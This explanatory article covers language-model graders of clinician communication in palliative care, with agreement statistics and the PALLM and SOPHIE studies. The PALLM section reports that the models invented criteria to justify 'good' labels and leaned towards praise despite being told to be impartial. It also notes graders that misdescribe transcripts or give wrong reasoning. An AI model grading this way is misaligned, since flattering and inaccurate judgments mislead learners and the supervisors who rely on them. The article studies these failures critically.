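# Automated grading of clinician communication in palliative care: how well language models match expert raters

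## What is graded and how agreement is measured

In automated grading of clinician communication, a language model judges how well a doctor or nurse talks with a patient. In palliative care, the branch of medicine that tries to relieve the suffering of people with grave illness, the model usually grades a serious-illness conversation, in which a clinician and a patient or family discuss prognosis, values, treatment choices or dying. The model receives what the clinician said and an expert rubric, which is a set of written criteria from clinicians or communication specialists, and returns a label or a score. The research literature often calls a model used this way an "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model), or more plainly, a grader.

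The main attraction of automated grading is that it saves time. *Artificial Authority*, a Mayo Clinic review (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), cites a test on summaries of patient records in which a model took 22 seconds per evaluation and physicians took about ten minutes. A medical school is unlikely to have enough expert hours to comment on every practice conversation its students have.

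The usefulness of automated grades depends first on how well they match experts' grades. This is hard to measure because experts disagree with each other, sometimes badly, and a model that usually agrees with them may still tend to pass poor replies.

### The conversation itself

One common script for these talks is the *Serious Illness Conversation Guide* (2023) from Ariadne Labs, a joint research centre of Brigham and Women's Hospital and the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. The clinician asks permission to talk, finds out what the patient already understands, and asks how much more the patient wants to know. The clinician then shares the prognosis, which can be framed as a span of time, a likely loss of function, or uncertainty. Next, the clinician asks about the patient's goals, worries, sources of strength, and how much they would go through for the chance of more time, then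 makes a recommendation based on the answers. In *Core elements of serious illness conversations*, Baxter, Pusa and colleagues (2023) reviewed 64 articles on the guide and its training programme. They found that clinics had adapted the guide for children, kidney patients and emergency departments, among others, but that the same general questions and structure suited most settings.

Between the prognosis and the questions, the guide has a short instruction to pause, allow silence, and validate and explore emotions. Clinicians skip this step more easily than any other. *Redesigning a Serious Illness Conversation Guide* (2026) reports that 59 experts and clinicians and 11 patients and caregivers worked on the latest revision, whose additions include a prompt to respond to emotion.

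In an invented example, a woman with lung cancer has just heard that the disease has spread to her liver. She says that her daughter is getting married in June and that she keeps thinking she won't be there. One oncologist replies that about three patients in ten respond to the next drug, and that the team will repeat the scan in eight weeks. Another says, "You're frightened of missing it. Tell me about the wedding," and then waits. The first oncologist gives information she had not asked for, though it may all be true and she may well want to hear it ten minutes later.

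In recordings of real visits, many replies to patients' feelings are about drugs and scans. In *Oncologist responses to advanced cancer patients' lived illness experiences and effects*, Van Meurs, Stommel and colleagues (2022) transcribed 16 outpatient visits at a Dutch university hospital and found 37 moments when a patient brought up a fear, a hope or some other experience of being ill. In 24 of them, the oncologist's answer closed the subject, usually with medical evidence or optimism. One patient, crying, asked how long she had left. The oncologist agreed that it would not be long, then explained why immunotherapy was not an option, and they did not return to her question. In the other 13 moments the patient kept talking, typically after the oncologist had hummed, said "yes" or "oh my", or put the patient's feeling into other words. Sixteen visits at one hospital are a small sample, and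 the method shows what followed each reply but does not prove that the reply caused it. Still, *'It's given us the opportunity'*, a British study of such conversations, cites an earlier content analysis that also found clinicians often struggled with emotional language and moved the talk to treatment options.

It is practical to deal with the feeling first because strong emotion can overwhelm a person's ability to take in information, according to *Integrating palliative care with intensive care for critically ill patients*. A person who hears figures too early may not absorb them.

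### How people rate such talk

Teachers of clinical communication have a standard list of ways to respond to emotion, called NURSE: naming, understanding, respecting, supporting and exploring. *NURSE statements for articulating empathy*, from VitalTalk, an organisation that trains clinicians in these skills, gives a sample sentence for each. The clinician names an emotion by saying that someone sounds frustrated. They show understanding by saying that the patient's words help them see what the patient is thinking, without claiming to understand everything. They can show respect by praising how hard the patient has tried, and support by committing to get the patient what they need. They explore by asking a focused question about what the patient meant.

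In the invented exchange, "You're frightened of missing it" names an emotion and "Tell me about the wedding" explores it. Rating even this exchange takes judgment. VitalTalk advises understating an emotion slightly when naming it, so a strict rater might have preferred "worried" to "frightened".

People can learn what to say from a list like NURSE, but it yields no score. To score communication, researchers write checklists with rating scales. Stubenrauch, Schneid and colleagues (2012), in *Development and evaluation of a checklist assessing communication skills of oncologists*, built the COM-ON ("communication in oncology") checklist. One part covers skills that any consultation needs. Another covers two hard situations: telling a patient that treatment will no longer aim at a cure, and explaining a clinical trial that the patient might join. Raters mark each item on a five-point scale with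 anchor points, which are written descriptions of what earns a given mark.

In *How to assess communication skills?*, Radziej, Loechner and colleagues (2017) later developed a general-purpose descendant, the ComOn Check, which has 12 specific items and one global rating, all scored from 0 (poor) to 4 (excellent). Two of the items come directly from NURSE. One covers naming and understanding the patient's emotions, and the other covers respecting, supporting and exploring them. Two psychologists refined the wording in ten steps, in which they rated batches of video, discussed their differences and rewrote the anchor points. At one stage they watched each video three times instead of two, but this did not improve their agreement.

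Ratings may come from an outside rater with a recording or from a standardized patient, someone trained to play the same patient in the same way for every learner. The two often rate differently. When Radziej and colleagues compared the standardized patients' overall marks with the psychologists' across 135 student consultations, the rank correlation was only 0.40. *Testing the ABCs of Serious Illness Program for Oncology Trainees* (Levine, Myers and colleagues, 2025), a trial of online training for 23 oncology trainees, found a similar gap. Outside assessors using the COM-ON checklist gave clearly higher marks after the course, by 0.59 of a point on a five-point scale. The standardized patients' marks, using a separate questionnaire, changed by 0.13, which chance could easily explain. The researchers had made the final scenario harder than the first, which may explain part of the difference,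 though the assessors watched the same harder scenario and still saw improvement.

Studies that report "agreement with human raters" may use quite different kinds of raters. Most tests of automated graders take the reference rating from experts. This rating is the human label or averaged score that researchers compare with the machine's.

### How far trained raters agree with each other

For numerical scores the usual measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between consultations, as opposed to differences between raters. Let C be the variance between consultations, R the variance between the raters' average levels, and E the leftover variance. Then, for a single rater's score:

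ICC, consistency form = C / (C + E)

ICC, absolute-agreement form = C / (C + R + E)

The choice of agreement statistic matters when one rater is more lenient than another. Suppose an expert gives four consultations 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a five-point scale, and a second rater gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The second rater is always one point higher, so ordinary correlation and the consistency intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) are both 1. The absolute-agreement ICC is 0.77 because it counts the one-point difference as disagreement. If the pass mark is 3, the lenient rater passes a consultation that the expert failed.

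In the study by Radziej and colleagues, two psychologists each rated all 135 videos. Depending on the item, they gave exactly the same mark in 31% to 77% of consultations, with ICCs from 0.41 to 0.84. For naming and understanding emotions, they gave exactly the same mark in a third of consultations, with an ICC of 0.64. The conditions were fairly favourable to agreement because the psychologists had helped to refine the anchor points, the consultations were five-minute student interviews, and the researchers used the consistency form of the ICC, which is not lowered when one rater is uniformly stricter than the other.

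Real consultations are harder. Niglio de Figueiredo, Krippeit and colleagues (2018), in *ComOn-Coaching*, used a close relative of the same checklist on more than 400 recorded visits between oncology physicians and their patients. Their two raters, also psychologists, trained for eight sessions of three to four hours each. The reliability they reached varied a great deal by item:

| What the raters judged | ICC |
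|---|---|
| Offers the patient a chance to ask questions | 0.88 |
| Checks that the patient has understood | 0.70 |
| Recognises and names emotions | 0.59 |
| Offers emotional support | 0.43 |
| Adjusts pace and pauses | 0.38 |
| Overall communication skill | 0.35 |
| Average of all items | 0.66 |

Two raters will usually agree on whether a clinician invited questions, because both can hear whether it happened. Deciding whether a remark amounted to emotional support also depends on personal judgment. Agreement was lowest on the overall rating, and the researchers dropped it from their analysis and used the average across items instead. Averages are steadier because some of the noise in individual marks cancels out.

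The same effect can make agreement look stronger when a study pools its raters. In *Objective Evaluation of a Simulation Course for Residents*, three raters scored young doctors who practised breaking bad news in a paediatric emergency department, and the ICCs before the course ranged from 0.40 to 0.69. Those figures are for the average of all three raters. The Spearman–Brown formula, the standard conversion, gives roughly 0.18 to 0.43 for a single rater.

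For labels, as opposed to scores, researchers use kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. *'We don't know for sure'* reports a mean kappa of only 0.16 between two coders after their first ten recordings, in which they marked talk about uncertainty in cancer genetics consultations. Both coders then coded everything and settled their differences by discussion.

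Inconsistency in expert ratings limits how closely a grader can match them. An ICC of 0.5 between grader and expert would be disappointing for whether the clinician invited questions but quite good for overall skill, which experts rate less consistently. Agreement also depends on which experts' ratings are used as the reference. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a review of 134 studies, describe one model whose same answers agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time and with the majority of experts 51% of the time.

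### How a grader works

The designer of a grader first chooses the unit to grade, which can be a single reply or a whole conversation. PALLM applies five metrics to single turns in scripted palliative conversations, while SOPHIE grades the "3E" skills after a conversation with a simulated patient. The designer then writes a prompt containing the rubric, the scale, the transcript and the answer format. Many designers also include a few expert-scored examples or instruct the model to write out its reasoning before giving a score.

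For the invented exchange, a line of the rubric might give 0 when the clinician ignores the patient's emotion, 1 when the clinician mentions it in passing, and 2 when the clinician acknowledges it outright. A sound grader would give the reply about the drug and the scan a 0 and explain in a sentence that the patient expressed fear of missing the wedding and the clinician responded with treatment statistics. The explanation is useful to a learner and gives a supervisor something to check. Checking is necessary because Li and colleagues found reports of graders that misdescribed the text or invented flaws in it.

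Of the 134 studies in that review, 132 used this kind of prompting. Eighteen combined the verdicts of several graders, and ten trained a model further to grade. OpenAI's GPT-4o was the most common grader, used in 34 studies, so much of the published evidence concerns models well behind the current ones.

Older models were much better at some judgments than others. In an experiment described by Genovese and colleagues, five open models, including Llama 3 and Mixtral, labelled written answers to patients' questions. Their average accuracy against the middle of three experts' labels was 0.99 for grammar and 0.49 for empathy, although neither quality had more than three possible labels. Grading communication in palliative care depends heavily on judgments like empathy, where the models did worst.

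A transcript also leaves things out. Radziej and colleagues faulted several older rating systems for working from transcripts or audio alone, because tone, pauses and gesture carry part of the communication. A tidy transcript of the Dutch recordings would omit the hums that kept patients talking. It also wouldn't show that doctor and patient could see each other's faces throughout the visits where patients opened up most. A grader that reads only words may give a low grade to a clinician who said little but listened well.

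### Agreement, and what it can hide

Many graders end in a pass or a fail, and then there are two ways to be wrong. A false approval is a pass for a response that the reference rating finds inadequate. A false rejection is a fail for a response that the reference finds adequate. Their rates are:

False approval rate = inadequate responses passed / all inadequate responses

False rejection rate = adequate responses failed / all adequate responses

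Suppose experts judge 80 of 100 responses adequate and 20 inadequate. A grader passes 78 of the adequate ones and 10 of the inadequate ones.

| | Experts: adequate | Experts: inadequate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 78 | 10 | 88 |
| Grader fails | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Grader and experts agree on 78 + 10 = 88 responses, or 88%. But a grader that passed everything without reading a word would agree on 80%, simply because most of the responses are adequate. Kappa corrects for this:

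Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each assigned labels at random while keeping their own overall pass rate. The grader passes 88% of responses and the experts pass 80%, so by chance both would pass a response 0.88 × 0.80 = 0.704 of the time and both would fail it 0.12 × 0.20 = 0.024 of the time, for a total of 0.728. Observed agreement is also 0.88, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.728) / (1 − 0.728), or about 0.56, which counts as moderate on conventional scales. The grader that passes everything gets a kappa of 0.

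The model wrongly rejects 2 of the 80 adequate responses (2.5%) and wrongly approves 10 of the 20 inadequate ones (50%, right-hand column). Neither the 88% agreement nor the kappa of 0.56 shows this difference in error rates.

A different grader could reach the same 88% agreement while failing 12 adequate responses and passing no inadequate ones. Its kappa would be higher, at 0.69, but its users would have the opposite problem of sending good clinicians back for remedial work.

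Two further measures, precision and recall, depend on what the grader is supposed to be finding:

Precision = correct uses of a label / all uses of that label by the grader

Recall = correct uses of a label / all cases that truly deserve it

For one grader on one set of responses, precision for the label "adequate" is 78/88, or 89%, and recall is 78/80, or 97.5%. For "inadequate", the same grader's precision is 10/12, or 83%, and its recall is 10/20, or 50%. Some papers combine precision and recall into an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.93 for "adequate" and about 0.63 for "inadequate". A paper that reports only the results for "adequate" has made no arithmetic error, but readers need the recall for "inadequate" to calculate the false approval rate, which is 1 minus that recall.

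The share of passes that are wrong also depends on how many responses are inadequate. In the example, 10 of the 88 passes are wrong, about 11%. If the same grader, with the same error rates, scored a class of beginners in which half of all responses were inadequate, it would pass about 49 of 50 adequate responses and 25 of 50 inadequate ones. About a third of its passes would then be wrong, and a learner who received a pass would have much less reason to believe it. Validating a grader on the work of skilled clinicians can therefore make it look safer than it will be with the people who most need correcting.

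Small test sets also make the false approval rate less certain. With only 20 inadequate responses, a measured rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Even a study with hundreds of responses can estimate this rate poorly if nearly all of them are good.

Across the healthcare studies that Li and colleagues collected, median agreement with experts was 0.83 (13 studies), median kappa was 0.78 (10 studies), and median correlation was 0.69 (13 studies). These figures are not comparable because each comes from a different set of studies. Even within a single study, agreement and kappa could differ widely. One model that evaluated educator dialogues and discharge summaries agreed with experts 80% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.59 because one rating made up most of the data.

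### Whether a better score helps the patient

All of these measures treat the expert's rating as correct. But a rubric is a theory about what helps patients, and a clinician may score well on it without patients noticing any difference in their care.

Training improves communication scores. A Cochrane review of communication training in cancer care, summarised in the Italian guideline *Psychosocial Care for Adult Cancer Patients*, covered 17 randomized trials with 1,240 health professionals. In the interviews that researchers analysed, trained professionals showed slightly more empathy (0.18 of a standard deviation) and were slightly less likely to answer with facts alone (0.26). In *Interprofessional communication skills training for serious illness*, Bays, Engelberg and colleagues (2014) tested 145 internal medicine residents and nurse practitioner students with standardized patients before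 and after a workshop. They found improvement on 8 of 11 coded behaviours, which counts as success by the field's usual standards.

The same research programme, documented on the University of Washington's *Improving Clinician Communication Skills* page, also asked real patients to rate the trainees' communication. In a trial published in JAMA in 2013, Randall Curtis and colleagues randomized 391 internal medicine trainees and 81 nurse practitioner trainees at two American universities to eight simulation-based sessions or their usual education. According to the palliative-care site GeriPal, each session lasted four hours, and no earlier study had tested communication training against what patients reported. The main outcome was the patients' average rating across 17 items, each scored from 0 to 10.

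Patients rated the trained clinicians 6.5 on average and the comparison group 6.3. The adjusted difference of 0.4 points was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.1 to 0.9). Families' ratings did not differ significantly either, nor did any group's ratings of end-of-life care. Depressive symptoms were significantly worse among patients of the trained clinicians, who scored 10.0 against 8.8 on a questionnaire that runs from 0 to 24, with higher scores worse. The adjusted difference was 2.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 3.8).

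The trial cannot distinguish between several possible explanations. Clinicians may not have carried the skills from simulation into practice. Trained clinicians may have raised dying more often and made some patients sadder, which would not necessarily mean the conversations were a mistake. Or patients may rate communication too generously or too vaguely for their ratings to reflect a real improvement, and only 44% of the patient surveys were returned. Curtis and colleagues concluded that the findings raised questions about the transfer of skills to practice and the adequacy of the assessments. The second question bears on automated grading because a grader learns to copy such assessments.

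*Oncology Communication Skills Training* describes a Japanese trial by Fujimori and colleagues in which two coders scored oncologists in simulated consultations without knowing who had been trained. The trained group did better on emotional support and on delivering information, and their real patients then reported significantly less depression than the comparison group's. Higher expert ratings therefore went with fewer depressive symptoms among these patients but more among the patients of the American trainees. Even if a grader had agreed perfectly with both sets of raters, its scores would not have shown this difference in patient outcomes.

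## PALLM: grading single turns in scripted palliative conversations

*PALLM* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), a University of Virginia study, was one of the earlier direct tests of an automated grader in palliative care. It compared labels from three language models with labels from health professionals for each clinician turn in scripted conversations. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Meta's Llama2-13b, a much smaller open model that a hospital can run on its own server. All three have long been superseded, so their scores are a poor guide to how a current model would perform. But the published figures are detailed enough to work out which way each model's errors ran, and the design has a gap that matters for later tests of this kind.

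### The scripts and the rules

Three clinical faculty members wrote eight scripts, four for a physician and four for a nurse, about pain management in advanced cancer and about prognosis and goals of care. Half the scripts showed good practice and half showed bad practice, such as interrupting the patient or using too many medical terms. Two other members of the clinical team labelled the scripts separately, then resolved their differences by discussion. Wang and colleagues do not report how often the two agreed before the discussion, so readers cannot compare the models' scores with the level of agreement between humans.

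The labels cover five metrics, each with a rule for good practice and, in three cases, a rule for bad practice:

| Metric | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Asks open-ended questions that invite the patient's perspective | No rule |
| Empathy | Acknowledges feelings, offers support and room to express emotion | No rule |
| Emotion | Acknowledges the patient's emotion; pauses ten seconds after difficult news | Answers emotion with facts and figures, or fails to acknowledge it |
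| Presence | Listens actively, paraphrases concerns, allows silence | Interrupts often or dominates the conversation |
| Clarity | Avoids or explains jargon; puts the next step of care in context | Overuses unexplained jargon; speaks in long, complicated sentences |

In the invented exchange about the June wedding, the oncologist who answers with response rates breaks the emotion rule. The one who says "You're frightened of missing it" satisfies it, and probably the empathy rule too, because the two overlap. The researchers drew a fine line between them. In one of their examples, a patient who did everything possible to prevent the cancer from returning is frustrated that it has come back. The provider earns credit for empathy by replying that the patient did do everything, and so did the team, and then earns credit for emotion by saying that it is frustrating and difficult.

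A grader cannot check for the ten-second pause unless someone has written it into the script.

### Three ways of prompting

The simplest prompt gave the model the rules and one or more segments to label, with no examples. The second kind added worked examples, each with a short exchange, the reasoning for each metric and the final labels. The researchers wrote eight examples of good practice and eight of bad practice for this, none of them from the test scripts. This technique is called chain-of-thought prompting. In the third method, the model reasoned through the same segment several times and the majority label won. (Later graders often poll several different models instead.)

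In one published example, a patient says that constant pain makes life miserable and that there are questions to answer before making plans. The provider says "I understand," suggests a meeting with the cancer doctor and family at the next visit, and asks whether anything is urgent today. The health professionals credited this reply with understanding and clarity only. GPT-4 graded it three times, adding presence in one attempt and omitting clarity in another. Taking the majority vote on each label removed both differences, so the final labels matched the professionals'.

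The model's reasoning was less sound than its result. In one attempt, the model credited the provider with understanding for setting out the next step of care, which is the criterion for clarity. Comparing labels alone counts this as a success, but the explanation would mislead a student about what the provider had done well.

### Turning the percentages into turns

Wang and colleagues report precision, recall and balanced accuracy. Precision and recall have the meanings given in the previous section. Balanced accuracy is:

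Balanced accuracy = (share of labelled turns found + share of other turns left alone) / 2

A model that credits every turn is right about all the turns that deserve credit and wrong about all the others, so it scores 50%, the same as random guessing.

The turn counts in this section do not appear in the paper but are derived from its figures for recall, precision and balanced accuracy. For example, when Llama2-13b judged clarity in the good scripts with only the rules, its recall was 100%, its precision 18.64% and its balanced accuracy 53.85%. It therefore correctly withheld credit from 2 × 53.85% − 100%, or 7.7%, of the turns that should not have received it. The precision fits 11 correct credits and 48 wrong ones (11/59), and the 7.7% fits 4 turns out of 52, which makes 63 clinician turns in all. The other four metrics give the same total, and the same method gives 34 turns for the bad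 scripts.

The published figures are slightly inconsistent. GPT-4's results on the bad scripts when given worked examples fit 75 turns instead of 34, so the counts here exclude them. The number of turns that deserved credit also varies between rows, mostly by one but from 12 to 20 for presence, although the professionals' labels should have been the same for every model. The figures below are therefore reliable to within a few turns, except perhaps for presence.

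| Good scripts | Llama2-13b, rules only: unearned credit | GPT-4 with voting: unearned credit | GPT-4 with voting: earned credit withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 27 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 3 of 33 |
| Empathy | 34 of 38 | 0 of 39 | 3 of 24 |
| Emotion | 43 of 48 | 3 of 49 | 6 of 14 |
| Presence | 45 of 51 | 2 of 48 | 4 of 15 |
| Clarity | 48 of 52 | 4 of 52 | 0 of 11 |

Llama2-13b answered "good" in 291 of 315 judgments across the five metrics, so it barely distinguished good communication from bad. GPT-4 with voting gave clinicians unearned credit only 12 times, and more often withheld credit they had earned.

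The model missed good responses to emotion most often. It missed 8 of the 14 with the rules only and still missed 6 with voting. The rules for emotion and empathy overlap, which may explain some of these misses, since a grader could count a kind remark as empathy alone. Some of the missed turns may also have been labeled good because of a pause. The published results do not show which explanation applies.

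Crediting a turn in a good script with a skill it did not show is a fairly mild error, because the turns were not poor. A clinician might, for example, just be saying what time the nurse will call. The bad scripts matter more for the false approval rate.

### Poor responses to emotion

The bad scripts contain 18 turns that the professionals labelled as poor responses to emotion and 16 that they did not. The models differed a good deal in how they handled them:

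| Grader | Poor responses missed (of 18) | Other turns wrongly faulted (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13b, rules only | 4 | 7 |
| GPT-3.5, rules only | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-3.5 with voting | 11 | 2 |
| GPT-4, rules only | 6 | 2 |
| GPT-4 with voting | 1 | 3 |

With the rules alone, GPT-4 missed a third of the replies that answered a patient's distress with facts or ignored it. Adding both worked examples and voting reduced the misses to one reply but produced one more false alarm. GPT-3.5 did slightly worse with voting, which is not surprising, because a majority vote removes occasional mistakes but keeps those a model makes most of the time.

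One miss in 18 turns is compatible with a true miss rate of about 1% to 26%, and six misses with about 16% to 56%. Even these ranges are probably too narrow, because the turns come from only four scripts by the same small team.

GPT-4 was better at detecting the other two kinds of bad practice, bad presence and bad clarity. Some clarity problems, such as jargon, are visible in the text. With voting, GPT-4 caught all 8 turns with bad presence and 10 of the 11 with bad clarity. It wrongly faulted 2 of 26 turns for presence and none of 23 for clarity.

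False alarms would matter more in a real clinic than they did in these scripts, where over half the turns in the bad conversations handled emotion poorly. Suppose only 5 in 100 turns in a clinic handled emotion poorly. A grader with GPT-4's error rates under voting would catch nearly all of the 5, but it would also fault about 18 of the other 95, so roughly four in five of its warnings would be wrong. Wang and colleagues imagine a smartwatch that vibrates when a clinician uses too much jargon. On these figures, jargon is a better candidate for a live alert than anything to do with emotion.

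### Invented rules and a lean towards praise

Wang and colleagues also asked the models to explain their labels, and they read the explanations by hand. With the rules-only prompt, the models often made up criteria, especially when they labelled a turn "good", and this caused many of the unearned credits. The models also leaned towards positive assessments even when told to be impartial. The researchers suspect this comes from training that rewards agreeable and harmless answers, but they did not test it. Worked examples reduced both problems in GPT-4.

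PALLM describes the leniency as strongest in Llama2-13b, reporting that it gave more "good" labels and fewer "bad" ones. The counts support only the claim about "good" labels. Given the rules alone, Llama2-13b gave 44 "bad" labels across the three metrics in the bad scripts, compared with 38 from the professionals and 34 from GPT-4. It seems to have applied whichever label was available, which would make it look lenient on good scripts and harsh on bad ones.

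GPT-3.5 had the opposite tendency. With the rules alone, it mostly answered "none", withholding 65 of the 98 credits that clinicians had earned in the good scripts and missing 13 of the 37 faults in the bad ones. A coach built on it would have been too harsh on skilled clinicians and too lenient on poor ones. GPT-4, also given only the rules, made the same errors less often, withholding 27 of 98 credits and missing 8 of 37 faults.

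### The error that the design could not detect

Every judgment in the study was a choice between two labels, "good" or "none" for turns in a good script and "bad" or "none" for turns in a bad one. Wang and colleagues present this as a first step and acknowledge that real conversations are more mixed.

The study therefore never tested the worst mistake a grader can make, which is to praise a harmful reply. That mistake matters because praise teaches a learner to repeat a bad reply, whereas no comment leaves them where they were. When GPT-4 missed a poor response to emotion, the result counted as "none". Nobody knows how many of those misses would have become "good" if that label had been available, but some plausibly could have, since the researchers saw models produce made-up reasons for a "good" label.

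The division also made the task easier than it would be in practice, because someone had sorted the conversations into good and bad before the grading began. And it prevented the professionals from recording lapses in the good scripts. In the voting example, the provider responds to the patient's remark about being miserable only by saying "I understand". A strict rater might call that a failure to acknowledge emotion, which is the criterion for a bad label. But because the script was classed as good, the only available answer was "none", which is the recorded answer.

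Understanding and empathy had no rule for bad practice. GPT-4 with voting reached a balanced accuracy of 94% on empathy, which shows that it could recognise empathy in conversations written to display it. Without a rule for bad practice, this score does not measure whether it would notice a cold or dismissive reply, except where the emotion rule also covered such replies.

### Training a smaller grader

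Hospitals have good reason to avoid sending recordings of dying patients to an outside company. Wang and colleagues therefore tried to improve Llama2-13b, which can run in-house, by training it further on examples of this one task (fine-tuning). They had too few real conversations to do this, so they used GPT-4 to write and label 3,000 short exchanges between patients and clinicians, varying the disease, its stage and the clinician's role. The training adjusted a small set of added weights, equal to about 0.05% of the model's size, which keeps the cost low.

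This method passes GPT-4's mistakes on to the smaller model. In one published sample, a patient with advanced breast cancer complains that the nurse has used too many medical terms, and asks for some comfort. The nurse apologises, explains that the cancer has spread to other parts of the body, and says not to worry. GPT-4 reasonably labelled the reply as bad on emotion, but also as bad on clarity, even though the nurse had just switched to plain words.

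Fine-tuning still helped overall. With voting, the share of undeserving turns that Llama2-13b credited in the good scripts fell from 68% to 28%. Its balanced accuracy averaged 81% across all metrics and both kinds of script, compared with 90% for GPT-4 with voting.

The average does not show, however, that the model missed more poor responses to emotion after fine-tuning. With voting, it missed 3 of the 18 poor responses before fine-tuning and 7 afterwards, while the number of other turns it wrongly faulted fell from 5 of 16 to none. Balanced accuracy, the study's main measure, rose from 76% to 81%, but the false approval rate, or the closest measure to it that this design allows, more than doubled. A hospital that chose on balanced accuracy alone would pick the version that misses more poor responses.

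Wang and colleagues' tables are weak evidence for their conclusion that more training examples steadily improved the results. With worked examples or voting, the good-script figures for 1,000 training examples are identical to two decimal places to those of the model before any fine-tuning. Three of the rules-only entries for 3,000 examples are identical to results for GPT-3.5. At least some of these matches look like copying errors. The voting results for 3,000 examples, which the comparison above uses, fit the expected number of turns once one apparent misprint is corrected.

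### The older rule-based system

The study grew out of CommSense, an earlier system by largely the same group, described in *CommSense* (2024). That system was designed to record a visit on a wearable device, transcribe it, and apply a mixture of older language-processing tools according to fixed rules. For instance, it labelled a turn as good understanding if BERT, a small language model from 2018, classed the clinician's question as open-ended. The team had trained BERT on Amazon reviews to recognise such questions. The division into good-or-none and bad-or-none scripts also began with CommSense.

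CommSense averaged a balanced accuracy of about 77% across the same metrics, well below GPT-4 with voting. But it did better than every version of GPT-4 on good responses to emotion, with a balanced accuracy of 85% against at most 76%. It found 85% of those responses, while GPT-4 with voting found 57%. The language models therefore did worst relative to CommSense on the skill that the serious-illness guides put at the centre of the conversation.

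Even this comparison may be unfair to CommSense, the older system. Its percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of turns in the sets of 63 and 34 that the language models graded. They nearly match the results of the earlier CommSense study, in which 40 health professionals and trainees read scripts aloud and software transcribed them. If the figures come from that study, CommSense graded transcripts containing errors while the language models graded clean text, and some of GPT-4's lead comes from better input.

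### Real conversations

The group planned from the start to move beyond scripted conversations. Its 2022 protocol, *Exploring the Use of Wearable Sensors and Natural Language Processing Technology*, describes a possible use in which oncology staff wear a sensor in clinic after a communication course, to see whether the skills last. The group predicted more than 80% concordance between the system's output and accurate transcripts.

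That work has begun. By August 2025, the team had recorded 51 palliative care encounters between 7 clinicians and 36 English-speaking adult patients, according to the University of Virginia's *CommSense* project page. The system now uses language models to measure how much each person speaks, how much jargon the clinician uses and how often the clinician expresses empathy. The researchers compare its output with human transcripts. They report "strong balanced accuracy" relative to the older methods but give no number.

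As of February 2026, the University of Virginia's *Publications* list for the project included no paper on how well the models graded these encounters. The newer entries cover how patients, clinicians and health systems might take part in or adopt such tools. Real visits mix good and bad replies within a single conversation, so they could test what the scripts did not, provided the grader can label any turn good, bad or neither.

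## SOPHIE: grading whole conversations with a simulated patient

A grader can also score a conversation as a whole, the way a human rater fills in a form after watching a video. Researchers at the University of Rochester have tested this on conversations between clinicians and actors playing patients with advanced cancer. The conversations come from their work on SOPHIE (Standardized Online Patient for Healthcare Interaction Education), an on-screen simulated patient that clinicians practice with. People scored the conversations first, and their scores later became the reference ratings for a language-model grader.

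### The three skills

The rubric comes from a teaching framework used at Rochester. *MVP—Medical Situation, Values, and Plan* (Horowitz, Hogan and Carroll, 2020) divides a serious-illness conversation into the three steps in its title and names three skills, the 3Es, that a clinician needs throughout.

Clinicians Empower a patient by getting their agreement before giving information, fitting it to what they want to know, and working out a plan with them. Just listing treatment options does not count. Clinicians are Explicit when they share information honestly, precisely and briefly. They Empathize by anticipating, acknowledging and exploring the emotions that the conversation brings up. A clinician might empower the woman who fears missing her daughter's wedding by asking how much she wants to know about the months ahead. If she wants to know, the clinician could be explicit by saying, "I'm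 worried that you may not be alive in June."

The first prototype, described in *Novel Computational Linguistic Measures, Dialogue System and the Development of SOPHIE* (2020), simulated a late-stage cancer patient who led the clinician from pain medication to test results, prognosis and treatment. *Validating a virtual human and automated feedback system for training doctor-patient communication* (Haut, Wohn and colleagues, 2023) tested a scripted version with 30 people from clinical backgrounds. Standardized patients gave higher overall marks to those who had practised with SOPHIE than to those with no training (6.0 against 5.1).

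To measure empathy, that version reported how often the clinician used personal pronouns, how positive the language was over time, and an average "empathy score" for the individual words. Users rated these measures among the least useful parts of the feedback, and the team later dropped them because they didn't account for context.

### A trial with human raters

From June to December 2024, the team randomized 51 students and practising clinicians to train with SOPHIE (26 people) or read a paper about the 3Es (25 people). The team first reported the results in a preprint, *AI Standardized Patient Improves Human Conversations in Advanced Cancer Care* (Haut, Hasan and colleagues, 2025), and then in a journal article, *Effects of a Generative AI Virtual Patient on Serious Illness Communication Skills* (Haut, Hasan and colleagues, 2026).

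In the trial, SOPHIE simulated a 60-year-old woman with incurable lung cancer. A script set the direction of her replies, and GPT-3.5 Turbo worded them. Her distress grew if the clinician ignored it. Participants had three short conversations with her, one for each skill, and got automated feedback after each. The training took at most 30 minutes.

Before and after it, every participant spoke by video with a human standardized patient, who then rated them. Four other actors, who work with Rochester's communication course, rated the recordings without knowing which group a participant was in or which conversation came first. The form had 18 items, including whether the participant asked permission to share the prognosis (Empower), described the spread of the cancer without euphemism or jargon (Be Explicit), and used silence well when the patient became emotional (Empathize). The researchers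 averaged the five ratings and put them on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Skill | Reading group, before and after | SOPHIE group, before and after | Extra gain with SOPHIE (95% interval) | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empower | 0.49, 0.55 | 0.41, 0.58 | 0.11 (0.04 to 0.17) | 0.85 |
| Be Explicit | 0.71, 0.75 | 0.66, 0.79 | 0.08 (0.03 to 0.13) | 0.87 |
| Empathize | 0.58, 0.65 | 0.51, 0.65 | 0.07 (0.01 to 0.13) | 0.59 |
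| Overall | 0.59, 0.65 | 0.52, 0.67 | 0.09 (0.04 to 0.14) | 0.92 |

The effect sizes come from the preprint and are reported as Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two groups' gains divided by how much gains vary from person to person. By convention, a d of 0.8 is large.

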